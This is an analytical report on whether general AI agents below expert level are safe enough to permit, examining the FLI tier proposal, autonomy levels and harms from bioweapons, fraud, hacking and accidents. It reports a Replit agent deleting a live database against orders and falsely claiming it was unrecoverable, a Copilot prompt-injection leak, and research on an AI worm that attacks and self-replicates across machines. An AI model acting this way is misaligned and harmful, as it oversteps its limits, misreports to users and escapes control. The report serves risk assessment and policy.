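# Risks from general autonomous AI agents kept below expert-level capability

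## What would be permitted, and the case for permitting it

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a task over many steps, taking actions such as sending messages, editing files and buying things. Some agents do only one kind of work, such as trading shares. General agents can take on most tasks that a person could do at a computer, including tasks they weren't trained for. Some proposals for regulating AI made since 2025 would ban, or nearly ban, general agents that match human experts across a broad range of tasks. They would allow general agents that fall short of experts ("below-expert agents") under certain conditions.

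Whether below-expert agents are safe enough to permit depends on where the danger of AI comes from. Limiting their skill removes most of the danger if it comes mostly from expertise, but may remove little if it comes from many agents acting without supervision.

### Models, agents and copies

An agent is built around a model, which today is almost always a neural network: a set of billions or even trillions of numbers called weights. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes training as repeatedly adjusting the weights so that the network scores better on some task.

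A model by itself takes in text or images and outputs an answer. The harness is the software that turns those answers into actions. It gives the model instructions, a memory and tools, such as a browser or a program that sends email. It also runs a loop in which the model reads the state of the task and outputs a next step, and the harness carries out that step and feeds back the result, until the task ends or some limit stops it. The model and harness together make the agent, and a copy is one running instance of it. A company with enough computers can run fifty thousand copies, all with the same skills and flaws because they share the same weights.

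Some developers keep their model's weights secret and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". The research group Epoch AI explains in *Open-weight models* that anyone can download, run and build on such a model. Aguirre warns that anyone who has the weights can also remove the model's safety measures by training it further.

Suppose a company applies for a permit to sell small firms a general office agent that chases invoices, books travel and answers routine mail. It has taken an open-weight model that testers rate below expert level and built a harness that gives the model email, a browser, a payment account and the means to write and run code. The company plans to run 20,000 copies, each taking 500 actions a day, for a total of 10 million actions a day, or about 3.65 billion a year. The applicant is invented, but the business is plausible.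 Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) forecast that open models would take a growing share of repetitive automation, including back-office work. Having people approve every action would be unworkable, because at ten seconds an approval it would take about 3,500 people working eight-hour days.

### Three properties and five tiers

The distinction between the two kinds of general agent comes from *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (February 2025), a proposal by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The proposal uses AGI, normally short for artificial general intelligence, to mean "autonomous general intelligence", and counts how many of those three properties a system has to a high degree.

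A system is strong in autonomy if it can perform many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight or intervention. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify. A system is strong in generality if it has a wide scope, performs tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. It is strong in intelligence if it performs at the level of human experts on the tasks it does best. For a general model, the Institute adds that this must hold across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is strong in intelligence but not in generality.

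The Institute lists GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as an example of a system that is general but neither autonomous nor expert. The same model becomes a clumsy, below-expert agent when a developer adds software that runs it in a loop and gives it a browser. Autonomy therefore depends on how the agent is built around the model, and a developer can choose how much of it to allow. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as how far the designers intend an agent to run without its user, and distinguishes five roles for that user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a risky state or meets a condition that the user set beforehand. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

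A weak model can therefore run unsupervised while a strong one waits for consent at every step. But when *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes less capable agents acting autonomously, it is referring to simple, well-scoped tasks, and weak models struggle with long ones. Aguirre calculates that an agent must get each step right about 97 percent of the time to complete a twenty-step task correctly half of the time. At 90 percent a step, it would complete the task about one time in eight. Both figures assume that errors are independent and that the agent never catches one. An agent that can complete an office errand from start to finish is therefore already fairly competent, even if it is below expert level.

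The count of properties puts a system in one of the lower four tiers. The top tier depends on computing power alone.

| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities, including simulated attacks |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with the lab's national authority | Approval by national authorities of a company assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below an authorized level |
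| 3 | Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | Certified mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications, including controllability and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | More than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibition until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same |

The applicant's agent is strong in autonomy and generality but weak in intelligence, so it falls in Tier 2, where it would be permitted but substantially regulated. Tier 2 requires registration before training, and the national authority of every country where people can use the agent must approve a numerical risk assessment. Aguirre's version of the table also requires independent safety audits.

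The registration rule may miss an agent built on an open-weight model. The lab that trained the model may have built only a chatbot, which is general but passive, so it counts as Tier 1 and needs no registration. The applicant makes it autonomous after training by adding a harness. Aguirre's wording would cover this case, because he also counts a system as strongly autonomous if it "can easily be made to perform" many-step tasks. The Institute's definition has no such clause, and an authority that writes the rule into law would do well to add it.

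The applicant avoids Tier 3. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that the kind of proof Tier 3 demands worked for quite short programs and simple properties. A general agent on a large neural network is far from that, so Tier 3 comes close to a ban. The Tier 2 row doesn't require a kill switch or tests against malicious use. An authority might insist on both before accepting the company's number, but that would be its choice. The safeguards required of an agent therefore depend heavily on whether it is found to be below expert level.

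The effect of a rule also depends on whose definition of "AGI" it uses. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top human experts, a standard he says no single human meets. He places "expert-competitive" systems below it, which do most tasks as well as an expert and have significant but limited autonomy. An agent that matched ordinary experts across a broad range of tasks would be over the Institute's line but short of full AGI in Aguirre's sense, so a rule that permitted anything "below AGI" could allow agents that Tier 2 excludes.

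Aguirre would also allow lighter liability for below-expert agents. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm whether or not they were careless. A "weak" system, roughly one that is below expert level at its intended tasks, can earn an exemption if an agency or accredited auditor approves the developer's safety case. The usual rule then applies, and the injured party has to show fault. His example is a capable, trustworthy but limited personal assistant, which is very close to what the applicant wants to sell.

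### Which systems are still below expert level

When the Institute published its tiers, most general models were well below expert level. It had already rated OpenAI's o3 as strong in intelligence in February 2025, and the strongest models of 2026 now reach or pass expert level in many fields. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says that the model beat the foundation's baseline for human efficiency on 96 percent of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system navigates unfamiliar environments. That baseline represents people in general. GDPval, an OpenAI test, is a more direct measure for office work because it compares AI with experienced professionals. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, professionals with an average of 14 years in their fields designed the test's realistic tasks,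 which are drawn from 44 occupations.

A frontier model in a harness with broad permissions would now be a Tier 3 system. The below-expert class consists mostly of smaller models, older ones, and models that their developers have deliberately limited. Open weights do not show that a model belongs to this class. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average, on an index that combines many tests. In October it reported that GLM 5.3, one of the models it tracks, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the updates, which few people could do. Because some available models are expert-level, the applicant has to choose one below that level, and the authority has to check that it did.

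### The case for permission

The hard part of a Tier 2 application is putting a number on the risk. The Institute uses nuclear power as its model. It writes that regulators license a plant only after experts approve a study that puts the yearly risk of a meltdown below one in a million, though it cites no source for the figure. If an authority asked the same of the applicant's 20,000 copies taken together, experience could never supply the evidence. Showing from a clean record alone, with 95 percent confidence, that something happens less than once in a million years would take about three million years in which it does not happen. Nuclear engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, which fail often enough to count, but a neural network has no comparable list of parts to calculate from.

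What the number measures also depends on the definition of "major harm", which the Institute left undefined in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's draft bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), defines "catastrophic harm" as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, a billion dollars in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over any twelve months. The bill would not cover the applicant, since it applies only to developers of general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempts the firms that deploy them, but its definition is still useful. The twelve-month clause matters because it lets small losses add up. Spread over 3.65 billion actions, a billion dollars is 27 cents an action. If an authority counted financial losses along with property damage, a fleet of office agents could cross the threshold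 through small losses alone.

So the assessment has to rest on reasons for thinking that agents at this level cannot do major harm, or that people would stop them first. Put together from its parts, the case has four premises:

1. Causing a catastrophe takes expert skill.
2. An agent stays at the level at which assessors found it.
3. People can overpower what is weaker than they are.
4. Society already lives with billions of general, autonomous non-experts, namely people.

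If causing a catastrophe requires expert-level capability, and the agent stays below that level for as long as the permit runs, then the agent cannot cause one, and people never need to overpower it. If either claim is false, the case for permitting the agent depends more on human control. The comparison with people makes the argument more plausible but does not prove any part of it.

The claim about expert skill is clearly true in part. In *Engineering the future*, the chapter on AI tools in his essay, Aguirre imagines a malicious person who wants new chemical weapons. Today that person needs a lot of money, a team of chemists, and a way to persuade them to commit a serious crime. An AI system with the chemists' skill and complete obedience would remove this obstacle, and a below-expert agent presumably would not. But the chapter also lists harms that don't require expert skill: better scams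 and phishing, fake intimate images, and the disruption of public debate by machines that pass for people. Aguirre considers these risks manageable. Whether they could add up to something worse depends on how many agents are operating and how the harms are added up.

An agent's capability can rise above its assessed level even if its weights never change, because an agent consists of weights plus a harness. Aguirre himself observes that tools and scaffolding (his word for the software that connects models with each other and with their tools) can dramatically enhance what a system does. An assessment of the applicant's agent therefore covers only one combination of weights and harness, on one date.

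The best support for the claim about overpowering comes from the argument against superintelligence. Aguirre likens a person in charge of a superintelligent system to a fern in charge of General Motors, because the two differ so much in speed and range of action that "control" loses its meaning. If that difference is what rules out control, people should be able to control a system that is no match for them. Yet he leads up to the fern with another comparison, of a chief executive whose employees all work at a hundred times the executive's speed. Even if the employees are no cleverer, their speed is enough to make one doubt that the executive is still running the company, and a limit on expertise would not limit speed.

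The comparison with people probably makes the case feel natural. Aguirre grants that the world's many smart people are "more-or-less manageable", and office clerks are presumably more so. But the Institute's own reasons why AGI would be more dangerous than any individual human weaken this comparison. They are speed, memory, reproducibility, and the potential for rapid self-improvement and replication. At least one of these, reproducibility, has nothing to do with expertise, and the applicant's business plan depends on it.

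The proposal's supporters accept that these agents carry risks. *Engineering the future* says that systems with two of the three properties have wider uses than systems with one, carry higher risk and will take major efforts to manage. Aguirre compares AI tools to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger, because a chainsaw is dangerous but not inherently unsafe. He thinks such tools are "probably manageable" if they stay comparable in power to the best systems of early 2025 and people have the will to manage them. This position is more guarded than the four premises and easier to defend.

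### The view that autonomy is the hazard

Another school of thought starts from control rather than skill. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the more control people hand over to an agent, the greater the risk to them. All four work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, so they are not opposed to wide access to AI.

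The table ranks systems on five levels by who controls what, without regard to competence. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses which branch the program takes; at the third, which function to call and with what inputs; and at the fourth, whether to continue and what to do next. At the fifth, the model writes and runs new code, and the table lists only the system as being in control.

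Mitchell and colleagues then consider how greater autonomy affects fourteen values, from accuracy to truthfulness. They find mixed effects on efficiency and helpfulness, since people do get more done, but rising risks to privacy, safety and security. One reason is that errors compound. Unlike a chatbot's mistake, which misleads a reader, an agent's mistake becomes an action that later actions build on. A weaker model makes more mistakes, so limiting its skill makes this problem worse. The other reason is that developers become less able to block unwanted actions. While they write every function the agent can call, they can rule out, say, messages to third parties. Once the agent writes its own functions, it can act in ways they didn't foresee.

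Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews had rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. The computers weren't experts at anything, but they were dangerous because of their place in a chain of decisions that could end in nuclear war.

This argument gives good reason to think that risk rises with autonomy, but little basis for judging by how much. Mitchell and colleagues drew on product claims, surveys, news reports and earlier research but measured nothing, so they cannot say how much risk each level adds or whether low skill would offset it. It is also unclear which agents they would forbid. Their text reserves "fully autonomous" for systems that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table omits the constraints.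 The applicant's agent is therefore fully autonomous under the table's definition, but might not be under the text's if its code ran in a sealed workspace. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, reports that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet, so the term can refer either to products already on sale or to systems that nobody has built.

Autonomy becomes dangerous when combined with reach, meaning the tools and accounts through which an agent acts. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can use only a calculator. That agent is highly autonomous, yet it is hard to see how it could hurt anyone. The applicant's agent has plenty of both autonomy and reach.

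The Institute has since moved some way toward this view. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for independent oversight, and for review before development, of highly autonomous systems "where controllability is not obvious". It sets no skill threshold. Tier 2, by contrast, requires at most registration before training. An authority following the declaration would spend less time on the applicant's test scores and more on the agent's harness, checking whether the agent's code can reach the open internet, who can shut down all 20,000 copies, and how large a payment must be before it needs a person's approval.

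## Finding which harms need an expert

The claim that causing a catastrophe takes expert skill is too broad to check all at once, because harms differ so much in what they require. An authority can check it one harm at a time. It lists the harms serious enough to justify refusing a permit, breaks each into the steps an attacker must complete, and finds the step that requires the most skill. Then it asks whether an attacker without that skill could still get past that step.

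There are four common ways to cause harm without being an expert. An attacker can keep trying, if a failed attempt does little to set them back and they can tell that it failed. Many people or copies of an agent can try at once, or cause small harms that add up to a big one. An attacker with money can hire an expert or rent what an expert has built. And once an expert's discovery has been published as instructions or software, others only have to follow or run them.

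The hardest step matters so much because the steps' chances of success multiply. Suppose a plan has five steps, and a novice would complete four of them nine times in ten and the fifth once in a hundred. The plan then succeeds about 0.66 percent of the time. An assistant that makes the four easy steps certain raises that only to 1 percent, whereas one that lifts the hard step to one in ten raises it to 6.6 percent. An agent can therefore help a lot with most of a plan and barely change its chance of success, and a test score averaged over all the steps would not show whether the agent helped with the easy steps or the hard one.

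### Large harm and catastrophe

The list also needs a threshold. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 kinds of risk on a common scale. "Substantial" harm meant up to 99 casualties or $100 million in losses, and "severe" harm meant up to a million deaths or $10 billion. Only harm above a million deaths or $100 billion counted as catastrophic. The Future of Life Institute's draft bill sets the threshold for "catastrophic harm" at 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, which falls in the survey's "severe" range.

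The survey's threshold is ten thousand times as many deaths as the bill's, and people arguing about weak agents often treat the two as the same. This report uses "large harm" for anything that passes the bill's threshold and "catastrophe" for anything that passes the survey's. An authority may well refuse a permit over large harm alone. But evidence that an unskilled attacker can cause large harm doesn't show that they can cause a catastrophe.

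### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are the strongest candidate for a catastrophic harm that needs an expert. A contagious disease does most of its damage by spreading after its release, so a single successful attack could cause a catastrophe. An attacker would have to plan the work, get materials and a laboratory, produce the pathogen and release it. Production is usually considered the hardest step because it takes "tacit knowledge", the know-how people gain through practice and find hard to write down.

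The case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, suggests that money and training don't guarantee success. In the early 1990s the group was rich and had its own laboratories and members with graduate degrees in science. It tried to produce botulinum toxin and anthrax and released what it had made in and around Tokyo, apparently without killing anyone. The anthrax turned out to be a nearly harmless vaccine strain. The group did make the nerve gas sarin, which it used in two attacks in 1994 and 1995. These killed about twenty people and injured thousands, but were nowhere near a catastrophe. Aum is only one case, and its scientists had far less published knowledge to draw on than an attacker would have now. Still, it had already bought the kind of help that one might expect to make up for a lack of skill.

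AI might make that skill easier to get. According to METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, OpenAI's o3 had by early 2025 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That result doesn't show whether such a model can get a beginner through real laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The trial set five tasks that together model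 making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a safe stand-in for a dangerous virus. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and not everyone tried all five. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

This result is less conclusive than it looks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 percent, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The people with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, and 69 percent of them succeeded at growing human cells, against 55 percent of the others. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect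 is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

It is also unclear whether a lack of manual skill was the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the transcripts and notebooks for one core task. The task began with choosing the right materials from a list, which takes no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had asked for wrong materials as well as the right ones. Only 29 went on to use a combination and a method that could have worked. The others often didn't because the models had given them bad advice. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, or 41 percent, compared with 20 percent of all 60. The 41 percent may overstate how well novices would do with better advice, since the people who chose well may also have been better at lab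 work. But many failures happened at a step that a better model could do for novices, and Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

AI already replaces a good deal of expertise on steps done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that they beat experts on three of the four test sets that allowed a comparison. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that non-experts' odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high with AI. The Institute also says that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but it gives no success rates or comparison group.

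A small pilot also gives weak evidence that AI helps people with laboratory work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory attempted a routine, harmless task. Three of the five with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would still favor the AI group by at least that much about one time in four.

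Extra time may make up for a lack of expertise more than these trials can show. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate how long different laboratory skills take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one, running a whole procedure takes weeks to months, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. Aum's record fits that argument badly, since people with far more than basic training failed. But the estimates do suggest a limitation of Hong's trial, whose participants had 156 hours, or about four working weeks, while an attacker could spend a year.

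A trial of mid-2025 models is out of date for the strongest models of late 2026, but it is closer to the right test for below-expert agents. Participants could use o3, which the Future of Life Institute had already rated as strong in intelligence, so a below-expert model should be no more help as an adviser than the models in the trial were. But an agent can also operate specialist software itself. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested agents built on seven models. Many scored around 80 percent when asked which biological design tool suits a given function, but they did worse on realistic scenarios and operated the tools unreliably, often because they mishandled data.

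The user could also be the expert. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that agents let trained people test many more designs than before. If the agent does the routine work and the user can already do the hard step, limiting the agent's skill does little to prevent harm. Expert attackers are rare, but they need less help from the agent than novices do.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues give some idea of how much laboratory skill matters to the overall risk. They asked 77 forecasters and specialists for the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage. After learning the results of Hong's trial, the respondents lowered their median estimate from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They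 then imagined a later trial in which 25 percent of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5 percent of those without it. This fivefold difference in success rate only roughly doubled their estimate of the risk. Presumably they think that much of the danger comes from laboratory accidents and people who already have the skills, and that an attacker who can make a virus still faces other obstacles. These are opinions about a rare event, and the respondents had predicted the trial's results poorly, with virologists doing worst.

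The first premise holds up fairly well for biological weapons. Nobody has shown that a below-expert agent can enable a novice to produce one. But less and less of the computer-based work requires an expert, and an authority should test separately for planning, choosing materials and diagnosing failures instead of relying on one score for "biology".

### Fraud and extortion

A fraudster needs a target, a believable story, a way to take the money and a way to keep it. Persuading a careful person to hand over their savings may take talent, but a fraudster without it can message a million strangers and pursue the few hundred who answer. A failed message costs almost nothing and rarely leads to an arrest. Moving the money is harder, but other criminals sell that as a service.

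The applicant's office agent already chases genuine unpaid invoices, and it would need no additional skill to chase false ones.

Less skilled attackers can carry out extortion with software that specialists build and rent to them for a share of the ransom. They usually still have to break into a computer system and lock or steal its data. In May 2021 a partner of DarkSide, a group that rented out such software, broke into the business network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. The disruption to critical infrastructure might well have counted as catastrophic harm under the Institute's draft bill, even though the ransom was small and the disruption was far from a catastrophe in the survey's terms.

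Together, these crimes already do large harm. In 2024 the FBI's complaint center received 859,532 reports of internet crime, with losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 per report. Fraud accounted for most of the losses. At that average, losses would reach $100 billion in a year only with more than five million reported victims in the United States alone. Many victims never report, so actual losses are closer to $100 billion than the reported total. But banks, police and the public have time to notice and respond when the harm comes from millions of separate crimes. Fraud by below-expert agents is therefore a strong reason to expect large harm but a weak reason to expect catastrophe, unless something prevents that response.

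### Attacks on computer networks

How hard it is to break into a computer depends on how well its owner has protected it, so the authority's list needs separate entries for well-protected and poorly protected networks.

Large numbers can make up for a lack of expertise when targets are weakly protected. In 2016, three Americans aged about 20 built the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked cameras, routers and other household devices. Their program tried a short list of factory-set passwords and at its peak controlled about 600,000 devices, which they used to knock websites offline. After they published the code, others used it to attack Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and much of the American internet was unreachable for hours. The creators could program well, but the attack needed no new discovery, and the people who reused the code needed even less skill.

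AI now lets less capable people work on this scale. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, describes a Russian-speaking attacker, either one person or a very small group, who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. AWS rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker used commercial AI services to write the plans and most of the tools, found no new flaws, and relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages. At several organizations, the attacker also took over the system that manages staff accounts and targeted the backups, which often comes before an extortion attempt.

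Better-protected systems stopped the same attacker. AWS found the attacker's notes on an unprotected server, and they record repeated failures. When a standard attack didn't work, the attacker could not adapt it and moved on to easier targets. The notes are unusually direct evidence, but they come from someone careless enough to leave them exposed, and more careful attackers may do better. The attacker also used AI from at least two commercial providers, and AWS does not name the models. The case therefore shows what AI can add to a weak human attacker, but not that a below-expert model would have added as much.

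Tests of agents themselves show a similar pattern. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on hacking exercises in a sealed environment. The agents solved easy and medium exercises quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning, and typically failed to recover from their own errors. UK AISI found that by late 2025 the best models completed half of its apprentice-level tasks, and one model had become the first to complete some tasks that usually require more than ten years of human experience. Recovering from a failed attempt is therefore a good candidate for the step that needs an expert, and a below-expert agent would probably be unable to do it.

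However, published knowledge can get around that step. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program that spread partly by using an attack tool leaked from the US National Security Agency. The White House estimated that it cost companies around the world about $10 billion. Experts had to create the tool only once. After it leaked, anyone who could run it could use it against systems whose owners hadn't installed the fix. Limiting an agent's expertise doesn't stop it from running an expert's program. Experiments have begun to address the separate question of whether small models can also spread by themselves.

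NotPetya may be the most expensive cyberattack on record, but it cost only about a tenth of the survey's threshold for a catastrophe. Professionals working for a state built it using a leaked professional tool. A catastrophic cyberattack would probably mean keeping power, water or payments down across a large area for weeks while operators tried to restore them. No attacker, expert or not, has done that, so past attacks are little help in judging how much skill it would take.

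### Accidents and tricked agents

Accidents have no step that requires an expert. An accident happens when an agent has access to something valuable and takes a wrong action, and nothing is in place to stop or undo it. More skill makes the wrong action less likely, but the access and the safeguards depend on what people have connected the agent to.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had told it to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin was able to restore it. In the same month a product manager lost files to Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent. It had tried and failed to create a folder, didn't check, and moved the files into the nonexistent folder, so that each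 one overwrote the last. After Lemkin's case, Replit separated test data from live data, which reduces the damage whether or not the agent becomes more competent.

An outsider can also make an agent take the wrong action. A language model takes in its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so a sentence planted in an email or on a web page can act as a command. The outsider needs no access to the company's systems, because the agent already has it. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, that could have let a single email make it leak a company's data without anyone clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no customers it had affected. Finding such a trick takes skilled researchers, but people without their skill can usually copy a published one.

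The losses in these cases were small or nil, but human accidents show how they could grow. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The insurer Parametrix estimated the losses of America's largest companies at $5.4 billion. The people involved were professionals who intended no harm, and the damage was large because one mistake reached millions of machines at once. An equally foolish mistake by an office agent might waste only one customer's afternoon, unless many copies of the agent make it together or the agent can reach systems on which lives depend. An accident could become a catastrophe mainly through that kind of reach, as the false missile alarm of 1980 could have.

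### Whether failure makes weak agents safe

It is reasonable to object that weak agents fail too often to be dangerous, at least when the harm requires a long plan. At Aguirre's success rate of 90 percent per step, an agent would complete a hundred steps in a row only about one time in 38,000. Real agents sometimes catch their errors, but Liu and colleagues found that difficulty recovering from them is what limits agents. Producing a pathogen and attacking a hardened network both require long plans in which a mistake can waste weeks or alert the defenders.

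The objection fails for plans made of short attempts that are easy to repeat. A fraudster whose agent ruins 99 conversations in a hundred can still make a living from the rest. The objection fails more completely for accidents, because the mistake itself causes the harm. If one action in a million is a destructive mistake, the applicant's 20,000 copies would make ten such mistakes a day.

Incompetence can even make an attack worse. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He said he meant to do no damage. The program checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, so that owners could not block it by faking the answer. That was far too often, and copies piled up until the machines slowed to a halt. By the usual estimate, the program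 hit about 6,000 computers, a tenth of those connected. Morris was a talented programmer, but most of the disruption came from this misjudgment, and more skill at that one point would have made the program less harmful.

The most accident-prone agent may therefore be one of middling ability. People don't give an incompetent agent access to a payment account, and an excellent agent makes fewer mistakes with it. An agent just good enough to earn people's trust gets wide access and still makes a fair number of errors. This is an inference that no one seems to have measured, but the applicant's product fits the description fairly well.

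A finding that the applicant's agent is below expert level is useful evidence about the risk of biological weapons and attacks on well-protected networks. It is much weaker evidence about fraud and provides almost no evidence about accidents. To assess fraud and accidents, the authority would have to look at what the agent can access, how many copies run, and who can undo their actions.

| Harm | Step that demands most skill | Can something replace the expert? | Large harm without an expert | Catastrophe without an expert |
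|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Producing the pathogen and diagnosing failures | In part: AI helps with planning, and patience with basic laboratory skills | Unlikely | Unlikely, but one success could be enough |
| Fraud | Persuading the victim | Yes, numbers | Already happens | Only if losses multiply and nobody interrupts them |
| Extortion | Breaking in and locking or stealing data | Yes, rented tools and services | Already happens | No precedent |
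| Attacks on weakly protected networks | None that needs an expert | Yes, numbers and published tools | Plausible | No precedent |
| Attacks on well-protected networks | Adapting when a standard attack fails | Sometimes, with a leaked or published tool, until owners install the fix | Possible with such a tool | No precedent, even for experts |
| Accidents and tricked agents | None | No expert needed | Possible if a mistake reaches many systems at once | Only if agents can reach systems on which very many lives or a large part of the economy depend |

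## Testing whether small models can spread by themselves

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next with nobody directing it, as Robert Morris's 1988 program and NotPetya did. A conventional worm carries attacks that people wrote in advance, so computer owners can stop it by fixing the flaws it uses. An AI agent might work out a new attack for each machine it reaches. If a model far below expert level can do that, one unskilled person could start a worm that no single fix would stop, and limiting the model's expertise would offer little protection.

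An agent has more to copy than a conventional worm does. Its harness is small, but its weights can exceed a hundred gigabytes, and running them at a useful speed usually requires a large graphics processor (GPU), which few office computers have. Full self-replication means that an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on separate parts of this task. The models succeeded at many of them but posed no credible threat of self-replication. Two experiments in 2026 combined the parts, using models small enough to run on one GPU.

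### A worm that devises its own attacks

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm around an open-weight model released in 2025, which they did not train further. They set up an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, office computers and smart devices. Every machine had at least one weakness common in real companies, such as a published flaw that nobody had fixed or a default password. In each of 15 runs, the researchers started the worm from a single machine and left it alone for seven days.

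On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines and started a copy of itself on 20.4. The copies made further copies, for up to seven generations. (The paper describes the takeovers as 73.8 percent of the network, but that is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses. As a share of the 33 machines, it is 70 percent.)

Most of these copies did not include the model. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with GPUs, and copies on the others sent their questions to a model running elsewhere. In the main runs, that model always ran on GPUs the researchers supplied, which Guan and colleagues acknowledge may have made the worm spread faster. In a separate test, the worm installed and started the model on a new GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

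Each of the worm's attempts to take over a machine succeeded only 44 percent of the time. Two-thirds of the failures came from faulty code, after the agent had found the right weakness and chosen a suitable method. But a failed attempt set the worm back very little, and other copies could try again. If attempts were independent, at least one of four would succeed about 90 percent of the time. The worm took over a smaller share of machines than that because some were much harder than others, but repeated attempts still made up for much of its lack of skill.

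Earlier tests had found small models too weak for such attacks. Guan and colleagues argue that the models mainly lacked information, not the ability to reason. A small model stores less technical knowledge in its weights, so it may correctly infer what kind of flaw a machine has but fail because it lacks an exact detail. The harness looks up such details and gives the model only what it needs for the current step. A test on flaws published in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended, supports this explanation. With access to public advisories, the worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts.

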